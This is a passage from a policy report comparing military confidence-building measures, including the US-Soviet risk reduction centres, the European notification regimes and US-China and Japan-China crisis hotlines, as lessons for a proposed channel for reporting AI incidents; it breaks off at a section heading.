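In the autumn of 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and a NATO exercise led Moscow to raise the readiness of its forces. That November, a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner recommended that the United States and the Soviet Union set up centres to watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident.

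*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023) describes how the agreement of 15 September 1987 created two offices that mainly pass on messages required by other agreements. US senators had wanted staff who could also help manage a crisis and discuss nuclear doctrine, but the Soviet side insisted on a narrower role. The American office is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the defence ministry.

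Work at the U.S. Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) is mostly routine by design. According to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, officers work in three eight-hour shifts, someone qualified in Russian is always on duty, and written procedures cover each kind of message. Staff on the two sides also contact each other every two hours to test the link. According to the Federation of American Scientists, message traffic grew from 1,800 in 1988, under two agreements, to 15,000 in 1997, under twenty.

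An agreement on missile launches soon gave the centres more work. The 1971 rule covered only missiles heading towards the other country, and a broader rule in the 1979 SALT II treaty never took effect. Negotiators then tried to include one in a new treaty on strategic weapons, but when those talks dragged on, they took it out and signed it separately on 31 May 1988. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. Each notice covers a four-day window, so a short delay does not require another. Either side can withdraw with a year's notice.

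The United States and Russia still appear to notify each other of missile launches. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, but it said that autumn that it was still sending launch notices. It also notified Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and that the United States had not replied to Russia's offer to keep observing its limits. Most of the compliance data are confidential, but Alberque and colleagues infer that launch notices have continued since then because neither side has accused the other of stopping.

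Two episodes suggest that the centres are useful. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Washington sent a message through the centre instead, explaining that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In January 1995, by contrast, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radar. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether the rocket was an attack.

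Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a notice sent to the Russian centre would have prevented the scare. This is plausible, but Gottemoeller negotiated New START and is hardly a neutral judge of its procedures. No one can know, either, whether Moscow would have misread the 2001 alert if it had not received a message. The 1995 case clearly shows that an honest warning is useless if it goes to the wrong ministry.

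The centres' records also show that governments send some kinds of notice far more often than others. From 2017 to 2022 the American centre handled 12,892 messages under New START but only 26 about cyber incidents, although Washington and Moscow had added cyber notices in 2013. New START specified events that each side had to report, such as the movement of a missile, while cyber notices depended much more on a government deciding whether to report something. The AI incident channel is partly modelled on these centres, and governments could use it often or rarely, depending on how precisely they define an incident.

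### The European series

European governments worried about large military exercises because an army can assemble for an exercise and then attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was voluntary.

At Stockholm in 1986, the CSCE states lowered the threshold for announcing military exercises to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice period to 42 days, made observers compulsory at larger exercises and gave every state the right to demand an inspection that the host could not refuse. American officers first used this right in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

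The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on forces and budgets, with visits to check it. Later versions lowered the notification threshold to 9,000 troops. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and share the photographs. Members had made more than 1,500 of these flights by 2020.

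National verification teams carried out the inspections. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) supplied a communications network, staff in Vienna and a forum where members could raise complaints.

The series decayed gradually. Russia learned to keep its exercises just under the thresholds, or to call "snap" exercises, which need no advance notice. For the Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, slightly below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. Members could change the rules only by consensus, and after 2011 they never agreed on another full revision. SIPRI (2019), a peace research institute in Stockholm, also faults the measures for reflecting a Cold War in which huge armies faced each other in Central Europe, when the danger had since moved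 elsewhere.

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights, and Russia followed in December 2021. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document's complaint procedure to ask about the Russian troops on its border. Russia did not explain, skipped the meetings that followed and invaded within days. In 2023 Russia stopped sending its yearly data under the Vienna Document and left the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe.

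Under Open Skies, the American centre sent and received 1,004 messages in 2019, 578 in 2020 and none afterwards. But it received 1,561 messages under the Vienna Document in 2022, more than in either of the two previous years. Dozens of governments were still filing notices while Russia was invading Ukraine. A notification system can therefore remain in heavy use even when it fails to prevent war.

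No confidence-building measure can stop a government that has decided to attack. But the OSCE's procedure put Russia's refusal on record before the invasion, which a private exchange between Moscow and Kyiv might not have done.

### What statistical studies add

Case histories cannot show what would have happened without a measure, so a few scholars have tried to compare many agreements at once.

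*Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, covers 125 pairs of rival states from 1945 to 2006. They found 303 measures: 187 bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organisations. They scored each from 1 to 5 for expected effectiveness, with higher scores for costlier signals. A single exchange of information scores 1, regular exchanges score 3, limits with verification score 4 and shared defence policy scores 5.

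However, the scores reflect assumptions about what should work rather than measured results. The Incidents at Sea Agreement scores 3 and is still in force, while the treaty on conventional forces in Europe scores 4 even though Russia has left it. The dataset also omits most of the dates on which states abandoned an agreement, because its makers thought this seldom happened, so it cannot be used to determine which measures last.

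Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) tests whether peace lasts longer after stronger ceasefire agreements. It uses hazard analysis to estimate the risk of a return to war at each moment after a ceasefire, given that war has not already resumed. Fortna controls for how decisive the last war was, how deadly it was and how strong the two sides were, and finds that peace does last longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affect how long it lasts.

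Fortna's *Peace Time* examines whether states sign strong agreements only when peace is likely anyway. It finds that states usually invest more in an agreement when peace is harder to keep. If so, a simple comparison would understate the benefit of strong agreements. But the evidence comes from countries that have just fought each other, unlike China and the United States. The joint commissions come closest to a measure considered for AI, since they resemble the yearly naval review. There seems to be no comparable test of hotlines.

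*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* examines whether an institution helps. It compares 22 agreements since the First World War, rating 13 as full successes, five as partial successes and four as failures. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany success or failure. The results did not support the author's expectation that agreements between rival great powers would do better if the parties delegated the work to an outside body. Delegation was associated with success mainly where there was no great-power rivalry, as in Cyprus and Northern Ireland.

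Fifteen of the agreements scored in the article involved rival great powers. Two of the eight that capped national forces were rated full successes, compared with six of the seven that did not. The numbers are tiny, some ratings are debatable, and the article deliberately leaves out confidence-building measures. Still, the pattern fits the survival of the Soviet-American measures, none of which capped weapons.

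### Which features went with survival

| Measure | What it covers | Who runs it | Routine use | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Urgent messages | Technical crews, for leaders | Hourly tests | In force |
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Nuclear accidents, some launches | No office of its own | Unknown | In force |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Conduct of ships and aircraft | The two navies | Encounters and yearly review | In force |
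| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Notices under other agreements | Duty officers | Constant | Operating |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Long-range missile launches | The same duty officers | Every launch | In force |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | Shared missile-warning data | Planned joint staff | None | Never opened |
| Vienna Document, 1990 | Exercises, forces, inspections | Armed forces, with the OSCE | Frequent | Russia no longer sends data |
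| Open Skies, 1992 | Observation flights | Armed forces, with a commission | Over 1,500 flights | United States and Russia have left |

These cases are a weak basis for general rules. The five measures that lasted all involve the same two governments, and they depend on one another. The launch notices are sent through the centres, and both build on the agreements of 1971 and 1972. Historians also study these measures because they lasted. Perhaps the two governments simply wanted them more than the others, and their design matters less than it seems. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), who compared successes and failures in arms control with AI in mind, also give weight to both how much states want a limit and whether it is practical.

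*Narrow scope* is the best-supported explanation, because Washington and Moscow tried both a narrow and a broad version of a similar idea. Under the 1988 agreement, each government sends the other a brief notice before a missile launch. In 2000 they went further and agreed to open a centre in Moscow where 97 American and Russian staff would share data from their countries' warning systems. Talks on implementation stalled in 2001 over funding, liability and taxes, and Russia later tied a linked notification scheme to its objections to American missile defence. The centre never opened, but the launch notices continued.

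Having military professionals run a measure probably helps it last, but does not guarantee it. The navies have kept their agreement going through years of poor relations. Military professionals also ran the Cooperative Airspace Initiative, in which NATO and Russia shared radar data to spot hijacked aircraft, but NATO abandoned it when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Hotlines between leaders look more vulnerable. Alberque and colleagues find that India and Pakistan set up temporary hotlines between their prime ministers but often ignored or suspended them in crises.

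The evidence on whether *routine use* helps a measure last is mixed. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, regardless of the state of their relations. But the Vienna Document was in constant use when Russia abandoned it, and the accidents agreement has lasted with little visible use. Routine use may do more to make a measure reliable than to make it last, because a duty officer who regularly handles ordinary notices will know what to do with an alarming one.

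Symmetry matters most when one side starts to feel cheated. Russia began sending launch notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary missile code, in 2004. It stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States, which began only in 2010, was not doing the same. One-sided compliance has not worked well either. The United States kept sending New START notices for some months after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, hoping to bring it back, but Russia did not return. The measures that lasted require the same thing of each side, and both sides had large navies and missile forces covered by the rules.

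Measures could last without a regional institution, and having one did not guarantee that they would. Organisation may still matter, because the European measures asked for much more than the bilateral ones, including access to military sites, and had to satisfy dozens of governments. The bilateral measures also have some organisation: a staffed office in each capital, a fixed form for each notice and scheduled meetings between the navies. Four governments could set up the same things for AI without first founding a Northeast Asian equivalent of the OSCE.

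## Case histories: military channels between the United States and China

Since 1998, the United States and China have agreed on a direct line between their presidents, another between their defence ministries, regular talks on safety at sea, rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and a procedure for requesting an urgent call. Yet in four serious crises between 1999 and 2023, American officials who tried to reach Beijing waited for hours or days, or were refused. The maritime talks also broke down more than once, but resumed each time.

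### What each channel is for

The leaders' hotline dates from 1998. President Bill Clinton, appearing with Chinese President Jiang Zemin, predicted that it would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022).

The *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (MMCA), signed in Beijing on 19 January 1998, sets up regular talks between officers and is looser than the Soviet-American agreement of 1972. Its preamble mentions the experience that professional mariners and airmen share, but opens with a political reference to the three joint communiqués, in which Washington and Beijing set out their positions on Taiwan (U.S. Department of Defense, *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, 1998).

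The two sides wanted somewhat different things from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). China objects to American military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, but the United States considers it lawful. According to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*, Washington used the talks to address this dispute while continuing to send diplomatic protests and operate in the zone.

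The Defense Telephone Link is an encrypted voice and video connection between the two defence ministries. They agreed to it on 29 February 2008, after years of talks and a direct appeal from President George W. Bush to President Hu Jintao (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). Defence Secretary Robert Gates made the first test call that April and congratulated General Liang Guanglie on becoming defence minister (Baker, 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*).

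In November 2014 the United States and China signed two memoranda, the first on voluntary notice of major military activities and the second on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. The second followed a conversation between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping in June 2013, according to the preamble of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014). In September 2015 the two defence ministries added a procedure for crisis calls to the first memorandum and rules for encounters between aircraft to the second.

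More recent channels connect officers below the level of minister. In 2017 the two joint staffs agreed on a dialogue between three-star officers to reduce what U.S. Indo-Pacific Command called the risk of miscalculation. Theatre commanders can also talk to each other, which matters because they direct the ships and aircraft that encounter each other. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the Pacific, held a video call with the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea.

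### The 48-hour notice

The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice for routine calls, but in a crisis either side may request a call without notice, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, state the 48-hour requirement without the crisis exception and count it among the reasons for building a separate channel for AI.

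If an American and a Chinese aircraft collide at nine on a Monday morning, the Pentagon can immediately send a written request for a call, giving the names and titles of both speakers, the reason for the call, a proposed time and an alternative. The Chinese ministry should reply in writing by nine on Tuesday, accepting or declining. If the person requested is unavailable, either side may propose someone else, including someone more junior. The two sides should try to complete the call by nine on Wednesday. If the secure link is down, they should consider using an ordinary telephone.

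The 48-hour figure appears twice, as the notice for routine calls and as the preferred limit for completing any call, which may explain the confusion. The two ministers are free to talk within minutes, but the mechanism is weak because it is voluntary. A ministry can take 23 hours to refuse a call in writing and still comply with the procedure.

The 2015 text also provides for a yearly review in which officials discuss the circumstances of every proposed call. If it takes place, the review could help them find out why calls fail.

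### Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office, but many people in China did not believe this explanation. According to War on the Rocks, Jiang refused to speak to Clinton for several days and suspended contacts between the two militaries. The presidents spoke on 14 May, and senior defence talks resumed in January 2000.

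### Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan island, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days.

American officials in Beijing and Washington started making phone calls. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, so he was about as qualified as any diplomat to discuss a military accident. He waited 12 hours for the foreign ministry to respond. Pacific Forum gives the wait as 24 hours and quotes an embassy official, John Keefe, who called it "the day of phone calls not returned". The two figures may refer to different offices.

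Accounts of the leaders' hotline conflict more seriously. Karson and Koh write that calls on it went unanswered, while Pacific Forum says nobody used it. If Pacific Forum is right, the Hainan case is evidence that officials did not think the line worth trying, but it gives little indication of whether Jiang would have answered.

Afterwards Washington cut back military contacts, when Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld insisted on approving them case by case. In September officers from both sides met on Guam under the maritime agreement to discuss how to avoid another collision.

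Lesser incidents went similarly. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship and ordered it to leave. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, remembers that when Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." Officials of the two militaries spoke about a day later, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). In 2016 a Chinese ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea. Its crew acknowledged American radio requests for the drone, then ignored them. Neither ministry seems to have used the telephone link, although it had been open for eight years.

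### Taiwan, 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China regarded the visit as a violation of its sovereignty and held large military exercises around the island. On 5 August, China's foreign ministry cancelled the talks between theatre commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. According to press reports that week, China did not return calls from Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer.

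China did not formally suspend the Defense Telephone Link. Karson and Koh say it lay dormant and argue that the cancellations around it made it effectively unusable. In November, Xi and Joe Biden announced that a range of dialogues would resume, but a balloon incident interrupted the dialogues.

### The balloon, 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spying device, and Beijing called it a civilian weather balloon. Within hours US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. The Americans had already called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing, so both governments were withholding contact to show displeasure.

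Senior military communication did not recover until Biden and Xi agreed to restore it in November 2023, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025). In April 2024 Austin spoke with Dong Jun, Wei's second successor. Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, describes the call as one of many American efforts to repair relations. The maritime working group met in Honolulu the same month, about twenty months after Beijing cancelled its meetings. The recovery was only partial, and in November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin, which Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, describes as the first breakdown in a year.

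### Two ideas of what a crisis line is for

American officials value military channels most when relations are worst, because that is when someone is likely to misread an accident. Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defence, told senators after the balloon incident that the lack of contact was "really dangerous". He accused Beijing of closing channels to show displeasure and reopening them to show pleasure, which defeats their purpose if they are meant to be open in bad times.

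Chinese officials tend to treat contact as conditional on good conduct. China's defence ministry said it had refused Austin's call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, and that the shooting had set "a pernicious precedent". After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi included open communication in his account of a stable relationship, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations he also included respect for China's "core interests" and the three communiqués. Robson (2026) reports that in July China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, welcomed the warmer military relations and in the same speech listed four red lines, starting with Taiwan. A government with this view will find it hardest to answer a call just after its rival has crossed one of those lines.

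The sharper Chinese complaint, that crisis lines excuse provocation, reaches the public mostly through Americans who have dealt with Beijing. Michael Green, who advised two presidents on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that the Chinese are wary of anything that might normalise behaviour they consider provocative. His account is second-hand but consistent with how Chinese delegates use the maritime talks. In November 2025 they spent part of a meeting in Hawaii criticising American patrols in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, according to Particle.news' *U.S., China Wrap Hawaii Maritime Talks, Set 2026 MMCA Follow-Up*.

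The complaint has some logic if Beijing wants to stop surveillance flights near Hainan, because an arrangement that makes the flights safer also makes them easier to continue. He therefore proposes a trade in which China would regularise military communication, especially in crises, while the United States reduced close-in surveillance and announced its naval patrols in advance. Washington would probably resist giving up operations it considers lawful in exchange for more reliable communication. The argument also explains some refusals better than others. When China refused to talk in February 2023, the Americans had already shot down the balloon, so a conversation could hardly have encouraged them to do it.

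Another explanation is that Chinese officers may lack the authority to talk. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, attributes the problem to basic differences over what hotlines are for rather than to equipment. In China's system, political leaders consult one another slowly before anyone speaks, so two generals would have little room to improvise. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, found that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they said they would check with their leaders, and nothing more happened.

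The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If duty officers lack the authority to respond, the two governments could agree in advance on what they may say without permission. If Beijing is withholding contact as a punishment, better procedures will change little. The delays of 2001 and 2009, which ended within about a day, look more like slow consultation, though they could also have been deliberate. The refusal of 2023 was plainly political, since the ministry gave its reasons in public.

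The American Foreign Policy Council argues that American officials were wrong to conclude from Hainan that they needed quicker and more reliable lines, since a direct link had existed since 1998 and the real problem was that nobody answered. This is a fair warning against measuring progress by the number of channels. But it doesn't make procedure irrelevant, because rules about who may answer, and how soon, might shorten a delay caused by consultation.

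### From November 2025 to December 2026

In early November 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong Jun in Kuala Lumpur and announced that they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate any problems". They would meet again to settle the details, according to The Watch's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to ‘deconflict and de-escalate’* (2025). Several channels already existed on paper, but the same article cites a Politico assessment that the talks of 2024 and 2025 had not produced a dependable crisis link, either between senior leaders or between commanders at sea.

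Contacts became more frequent in 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, Xi said that the two sides should make good use of their military channels. The maritime working group met in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) described the meeting as a discussion between operators. In July, Pentagon official Alvaro Smith told guests at the Chinese embassy that military communication was "stronger than it has been in years".

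Paparo then met Yang Zhibin, head of the Eastern Theatre Command, at a conference in Canada between 31 August and 2 September. It was their first bilateral meeting, according to *美太平洋司令會晤解放軍東部戰區司令 中媒：台灣應讀懂3信號* (鄭, 2026). Yang's command faces Taiwan, so this may be the most useful of the new contacts if a crisis starts there.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It also lists a bilateral channel for AI incidents. On 2 and 3 November, a working group on crisis communication met in Washington. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon director for China policy, led the American delegation, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese one. They discussed "additional channels" and faster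 ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

Neither side's account of that meeting mentions a signed memorandum, and the memorandum appears to have still been unfinished in early December. In Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), China's defence ministry said the talks were meant to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and to avoid misjudgment. That leaves open what would happen to the working group if the presidents fell out.

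The maritime officers met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They reviewed how each side had applied the encounter rules over the year and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

Turnover among senior Chinese officers is a further difficulty. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Communist Party confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including several from theatre commands. One was Liu Zhenli, the former joint staff chief, whose video call with his American counterpart in December 2023 had helped to reopen contact after the balloon crisis. Fang Fenghui, who signed the joint staff agreement for China in 2017, lost his post within weeks and later went to prison. American officers who get to know a Chinese general cannot count on him staying in his post.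 Chinese officers who have seen so many colleagues removed may also be less willing to speak without clearance.

### Why the maritime talks kept resuming

The maritime talks seem more reliable than the telephone partly because people judge the two by different standards. A meeting can take place twenty months late and still count as a resumption, while an urgent call that comes even two days late has failed. In August 2022 the talks failed as completely as the telephone did, because Beijing cancelled them. Judged by whether they work in the worst week of a crisis, the talks have not done much better than the calls.

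The talks still have advantages. Officers discuss past encounters from positions their superiors approved weeks earlier, so nobody has to speak for the country without instructions. Each side can also raise its own grievance, the Americans about dangerous flying and the Chinese about the patrols and surveillance that bring American forces close to China. Beijing can restart such meetings without appearing to forgive anything, whereas a minister who takes a call from Washington the day after an insult may look weak at home. The low political stakes make the talks easier to resume, but also convenient to cancel.

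It is less certain whether the encounter rules make encounters safer. They had been in place since 2014 and 2015, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Beijing had cancelled the maritime meetings for much of those two years, so the figure cannot show whether the rules fail when officers are meeting to review them.

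Given this record, written incident notices with a fixed form and regular reviews seem more suitable for AI than any measure that needs a Chinese minister to answer the phone within minutes. A hotline could still be useful if duty officers on both sides had standing permission to acknowledge a message, confirm that they understood it and pass on a few agreed facts. Chinese staff already answer test calls, so this would extend current practice.

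Moving the line to civilian agencies would not by itself solve the problem. Karson and Koh recommend civilian agencies for an AI channel, partly because military channels are so easily disrupted. But in 2001 Prueher waited twelve hours for the foreign ministry, which is civilian. There is also little public evidence of how quickly Washington would answer a call from Beijing, since in these crises the Americans were the ones calling.

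## Case histories: Japan, China and the two Koreas

Japan and China took sixteen years to get from agreeing on a military communication mechanism to making the first call on its hotline. There is no public record of anyone using the line since. North and South Korea went much further in 2018, agreeing to buffer zones and no-fly areas along their border, but the agreement collapsed within six years. Some less ambitious arrangements have lasted better, including a code of signals for warships and several lines between Chinese and South Korean military commands.

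### The Japan-China hotline

In April 2007 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and Premier Wen Jiabao agreed that their defence authorities should find a way to prevent incidents at sea. Officials had a general framework by June 2012. That September the Japanese government bought some of the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, and the talks stopped until January 2015. Yasuhiro Kawakami, a retired Japanese rear admiral, describes the negotiations in an account for USIP, a peace institute in Washington. He notes that in January 2013, while the talks were suspended, a Chinese warship aimed fire-control radar, which guides weapons, at a Japanese destroyer, and the two ministries had no crisis channel for discussing it.

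The Maritime and Aerial Communication Mechanism between Japan and China began operating on 8 June 2018. It consists of yearly meetings between defence officials, a hotline, and direct radio contact between ships and aircraft that meet. The two governments left open whether it applies around the disputed islands, because any boundary would have implied a position on who owns them.

The hotline took nearly five more years and opened on 31 March 2023. On 16 May the defence ministers, Yasukazu Hamada and Li Shangfu, spoke on it for about 20 minutes, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *First telephone call of the Hotline Between Japan-China Defense Authorities* (2023). Jiji Press' *Japan, China Use Defense Hotline for 1st Time* (2023) reports that the purpose was to confirm that the line was open, though Hamada also raised Chinese military activity around the Senkakus. Li lost his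 post five months later.

Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls* cites unnamed Japanese officials as saying that this was the only call. Tokyo has not disclosed any other use and says it is being careful about relations with China, so officials below ministerial level may have used the line without anyone announcing it. USIP's *How the Japan-China Hotline Can Help Stop Crisis from Turning into Conflict*, by the negotiator Michael Bosack, notes that neither government has said who staffs the line, whether they do so around the clock or how often they test it. Bosack sees some benefit in this secrecy, because ministers who publicise their calls tend to start using them for protests. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the line works.

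The agreement reportedly allows up to 48 hours before a conversation has to begin, the same limit as in the American arrangement with China. Beijing wanted the clause, but Japanese officials object that most encounters at sea or in the air end within minutes. A former cabinet official told reporters that the two sides had disagreed from the beginning about the line's purpose and urgency.

Kawakami thinks the hotline should connect the two countries' most senior officers rather than their defence ministers. Japan's minister is a politician and China's is a soldier, and neither is as close to events as a commander. This change might produce better-informed conversations, but it would not help if Chinese officers need permission from above before they can speak, as one Japanese official suspects.

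### Two intrusions in 2024

On 4 July 2024 the Japanese destroyer Suzutsuki entered Chinese territorial waters off Zhejiang province. China's foreign ministry said it had protested and that Tokyo had explained the entry as a technical error. Tokyo declined to discuss the ship's operations. Japanese newspapers reported that Chinese ships had warned the destroyer to turn away and that the Japanese navy later replaced its captain. Neither government has published the messages between the ships.

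Seven weeks later a Chinese surveillance aircraft flew through Japanese airspace near Nagasaki for about two minutes. It was the first such intrusion by a Chinese military aircraft that Japan had confirmed. In November Beijing told Tokyo that the crew had run into turbulence and had not meant to enter. If so, a duty officer could have given Tokyo that explanation the same afternoon.

In both cases the intruding government had an innocent explanation, which made these the easiest kind of incident for a hotline to handle. According to officials cited by Defence Blog, Japan tried to arrange senior talks over the line after both incidents. It tried again the following summer after Chinese fighters flew very close to Japanese patrol aircraft, once within about 45 metres. China did not agree to talk. The article gives no Chinese account, and Beijing may have preferred to deal with the matter through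 its embassy. The Suzutsuki case is still odd, because China was the injured party and would have been receiving an explanation rather than giving one.

### What counted as notice on 6 December 2025

The most serious test came a month after Prime Minister Takaichi's remark about Taiwan. On 6 December 2025 the Chinese aircraft carrier Liaoning and three destroyers sailed into the Pacific between Okinawa and Miyako. According to the Research Institute for Peace and Security's *East Asian Maritime Security* (2025), the carrier's aircraft and helicopters took off or landed about 50 times that day. Japan sent F-15 fighters to watch them. Tokyo says Chinese J-15 fighters then directed radar at the F-15s twice, for about half an hour in all.

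Three days later a social media account linked to Chinese state television released a radio recording to show that China had given notice. According to The Star's *China told Japan about air drills but not in enough detail* (2025), a speaker on the Chinese destroyer Nanchang announces that its formation is holding carrier flight training "as planned", and a speaker on the Japanese destroyer Teruzuki confirms receiving the message.

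Japan did not deny that this exchange took place. The *Japan Ministry of Defense Statement on the Radar Incident* (2025) confirms that a Japanese ship received a short message, but says it gave neither the scale of the training nor the airspace. China had also not issued the standard notices to pilots and ships, which state times and coordinates. China Daily's *Beijing* reports that Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, later said the Chinese ship had clearly given both the time and the location. The words China Daily quotes from the recording include neither, but the newspaper also says the Chinese ships repeated their notice, so a fuller message may have gone unpublished.

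The two governments also disagreed about the radar. According to Jiji Press' *China Claims Radar Lock-On Conducted for Search Purposes*, Beijing said that carrier aircraft of all countries switch on search radar during training. It accused the Japanese pilots of harassing the exercise, rejected Tokyo's protest and lodged its own. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi answered that the F-15s had stayed beyond visual range. In the Ministry of Defense's *Remarks by Defense Minister against China’s Claims on the Radar Incident* (2025), he also explains that a fighter uses the same radar for searching and aiming, and that the pilot who detects it cannot clearly tell which the other aircraft is doing. A rule against aiming radar is therefore harder to apply between fighters than between warships, which usually have separate equipment for each. AI software that both sorts surveillance data and selects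 targets would cause a similar problem.

The dispute over notice has the more practical lesson. Both governments accept that a message passed between the ships, but they disagree about whether it was adequate, and their mechanism did not prevent that argument. A notice about AI could easily fail in the same way. If a government told its neighbour only that it was "testing an autonomous system as planned", it could later claim to have given warning, and the neighbour could fairly complain that it had learned nothing useful. An agreed form with a few required entries, such as time, area and a contact, would remove much of this ambiguity.

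Tsubokubo (2026), in *China's Radar Illumination and Information Releases as a Hybrid Warfare Operation*, argues that the radar and the recording were parts of one planned operation to intimidate Japan and isolate it diplomatically. He points out that China made no comparable release after the 2013 incident, and that its response this time was fast and well organised. But three days is long enough for a press office to find a recording, and a government that believed its ship had given notice would also have wanted to publish the proof. Whatever Beijing's motive, an official who sends a notice to a rival must now expect that the rival may broadcast it.

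The ministers' hotline seems to have played no part. Jiji Press' *Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (2025) cites sources who thought it was not working, and a former defence minister, Tomomi Inada, asked the government how often anyone had used the mechanism. A senior Japanese officer doubted that a call would have helped much, because misunderstandings are more likely when relations are poor in normal times. The simplest part of the mechanism, radio contact between two ships, did work that day.

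### The mechanism at the end of 2026

Prospects had looked better on 1 November 2025, six days before Takaichi's remark and five weeks before the radar incident. Koizumi met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Malaysia that day and stressed the importance of using the hotline properly. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, they agreed to arrange a visit by a Japanese delegation to China's Eastern Theatre Command, as part of exchanges between units that had resumed that January after a break of several years.

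Neither government appears to have announced a second ministerial call since then. The yearly meetings have not recovered either. Officials held only three between 2018 and the end of 2025, the last in 2021. In October 2026 Takaichi told parliament that China was an "important neighbor" and offered to advance relations. China Daily's *Mixed signals won't help mend Sino-Japanese relations* (2026) dismissed this as a change of packaging. The following month Defense News' *China has ‘normalized’ naval presence near Japan since political spat of 2025* (2026) described a large flotilla of Chinese navy and coast guard ships that military experts thought might be aimed at Japan.

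Neither Japan nor China has renounced the mechanism, so they could revive it without negotiating a new treaty. For now, encounters are increasing and the meetings where officers would review them are not taking place.

### A code for ships that meet

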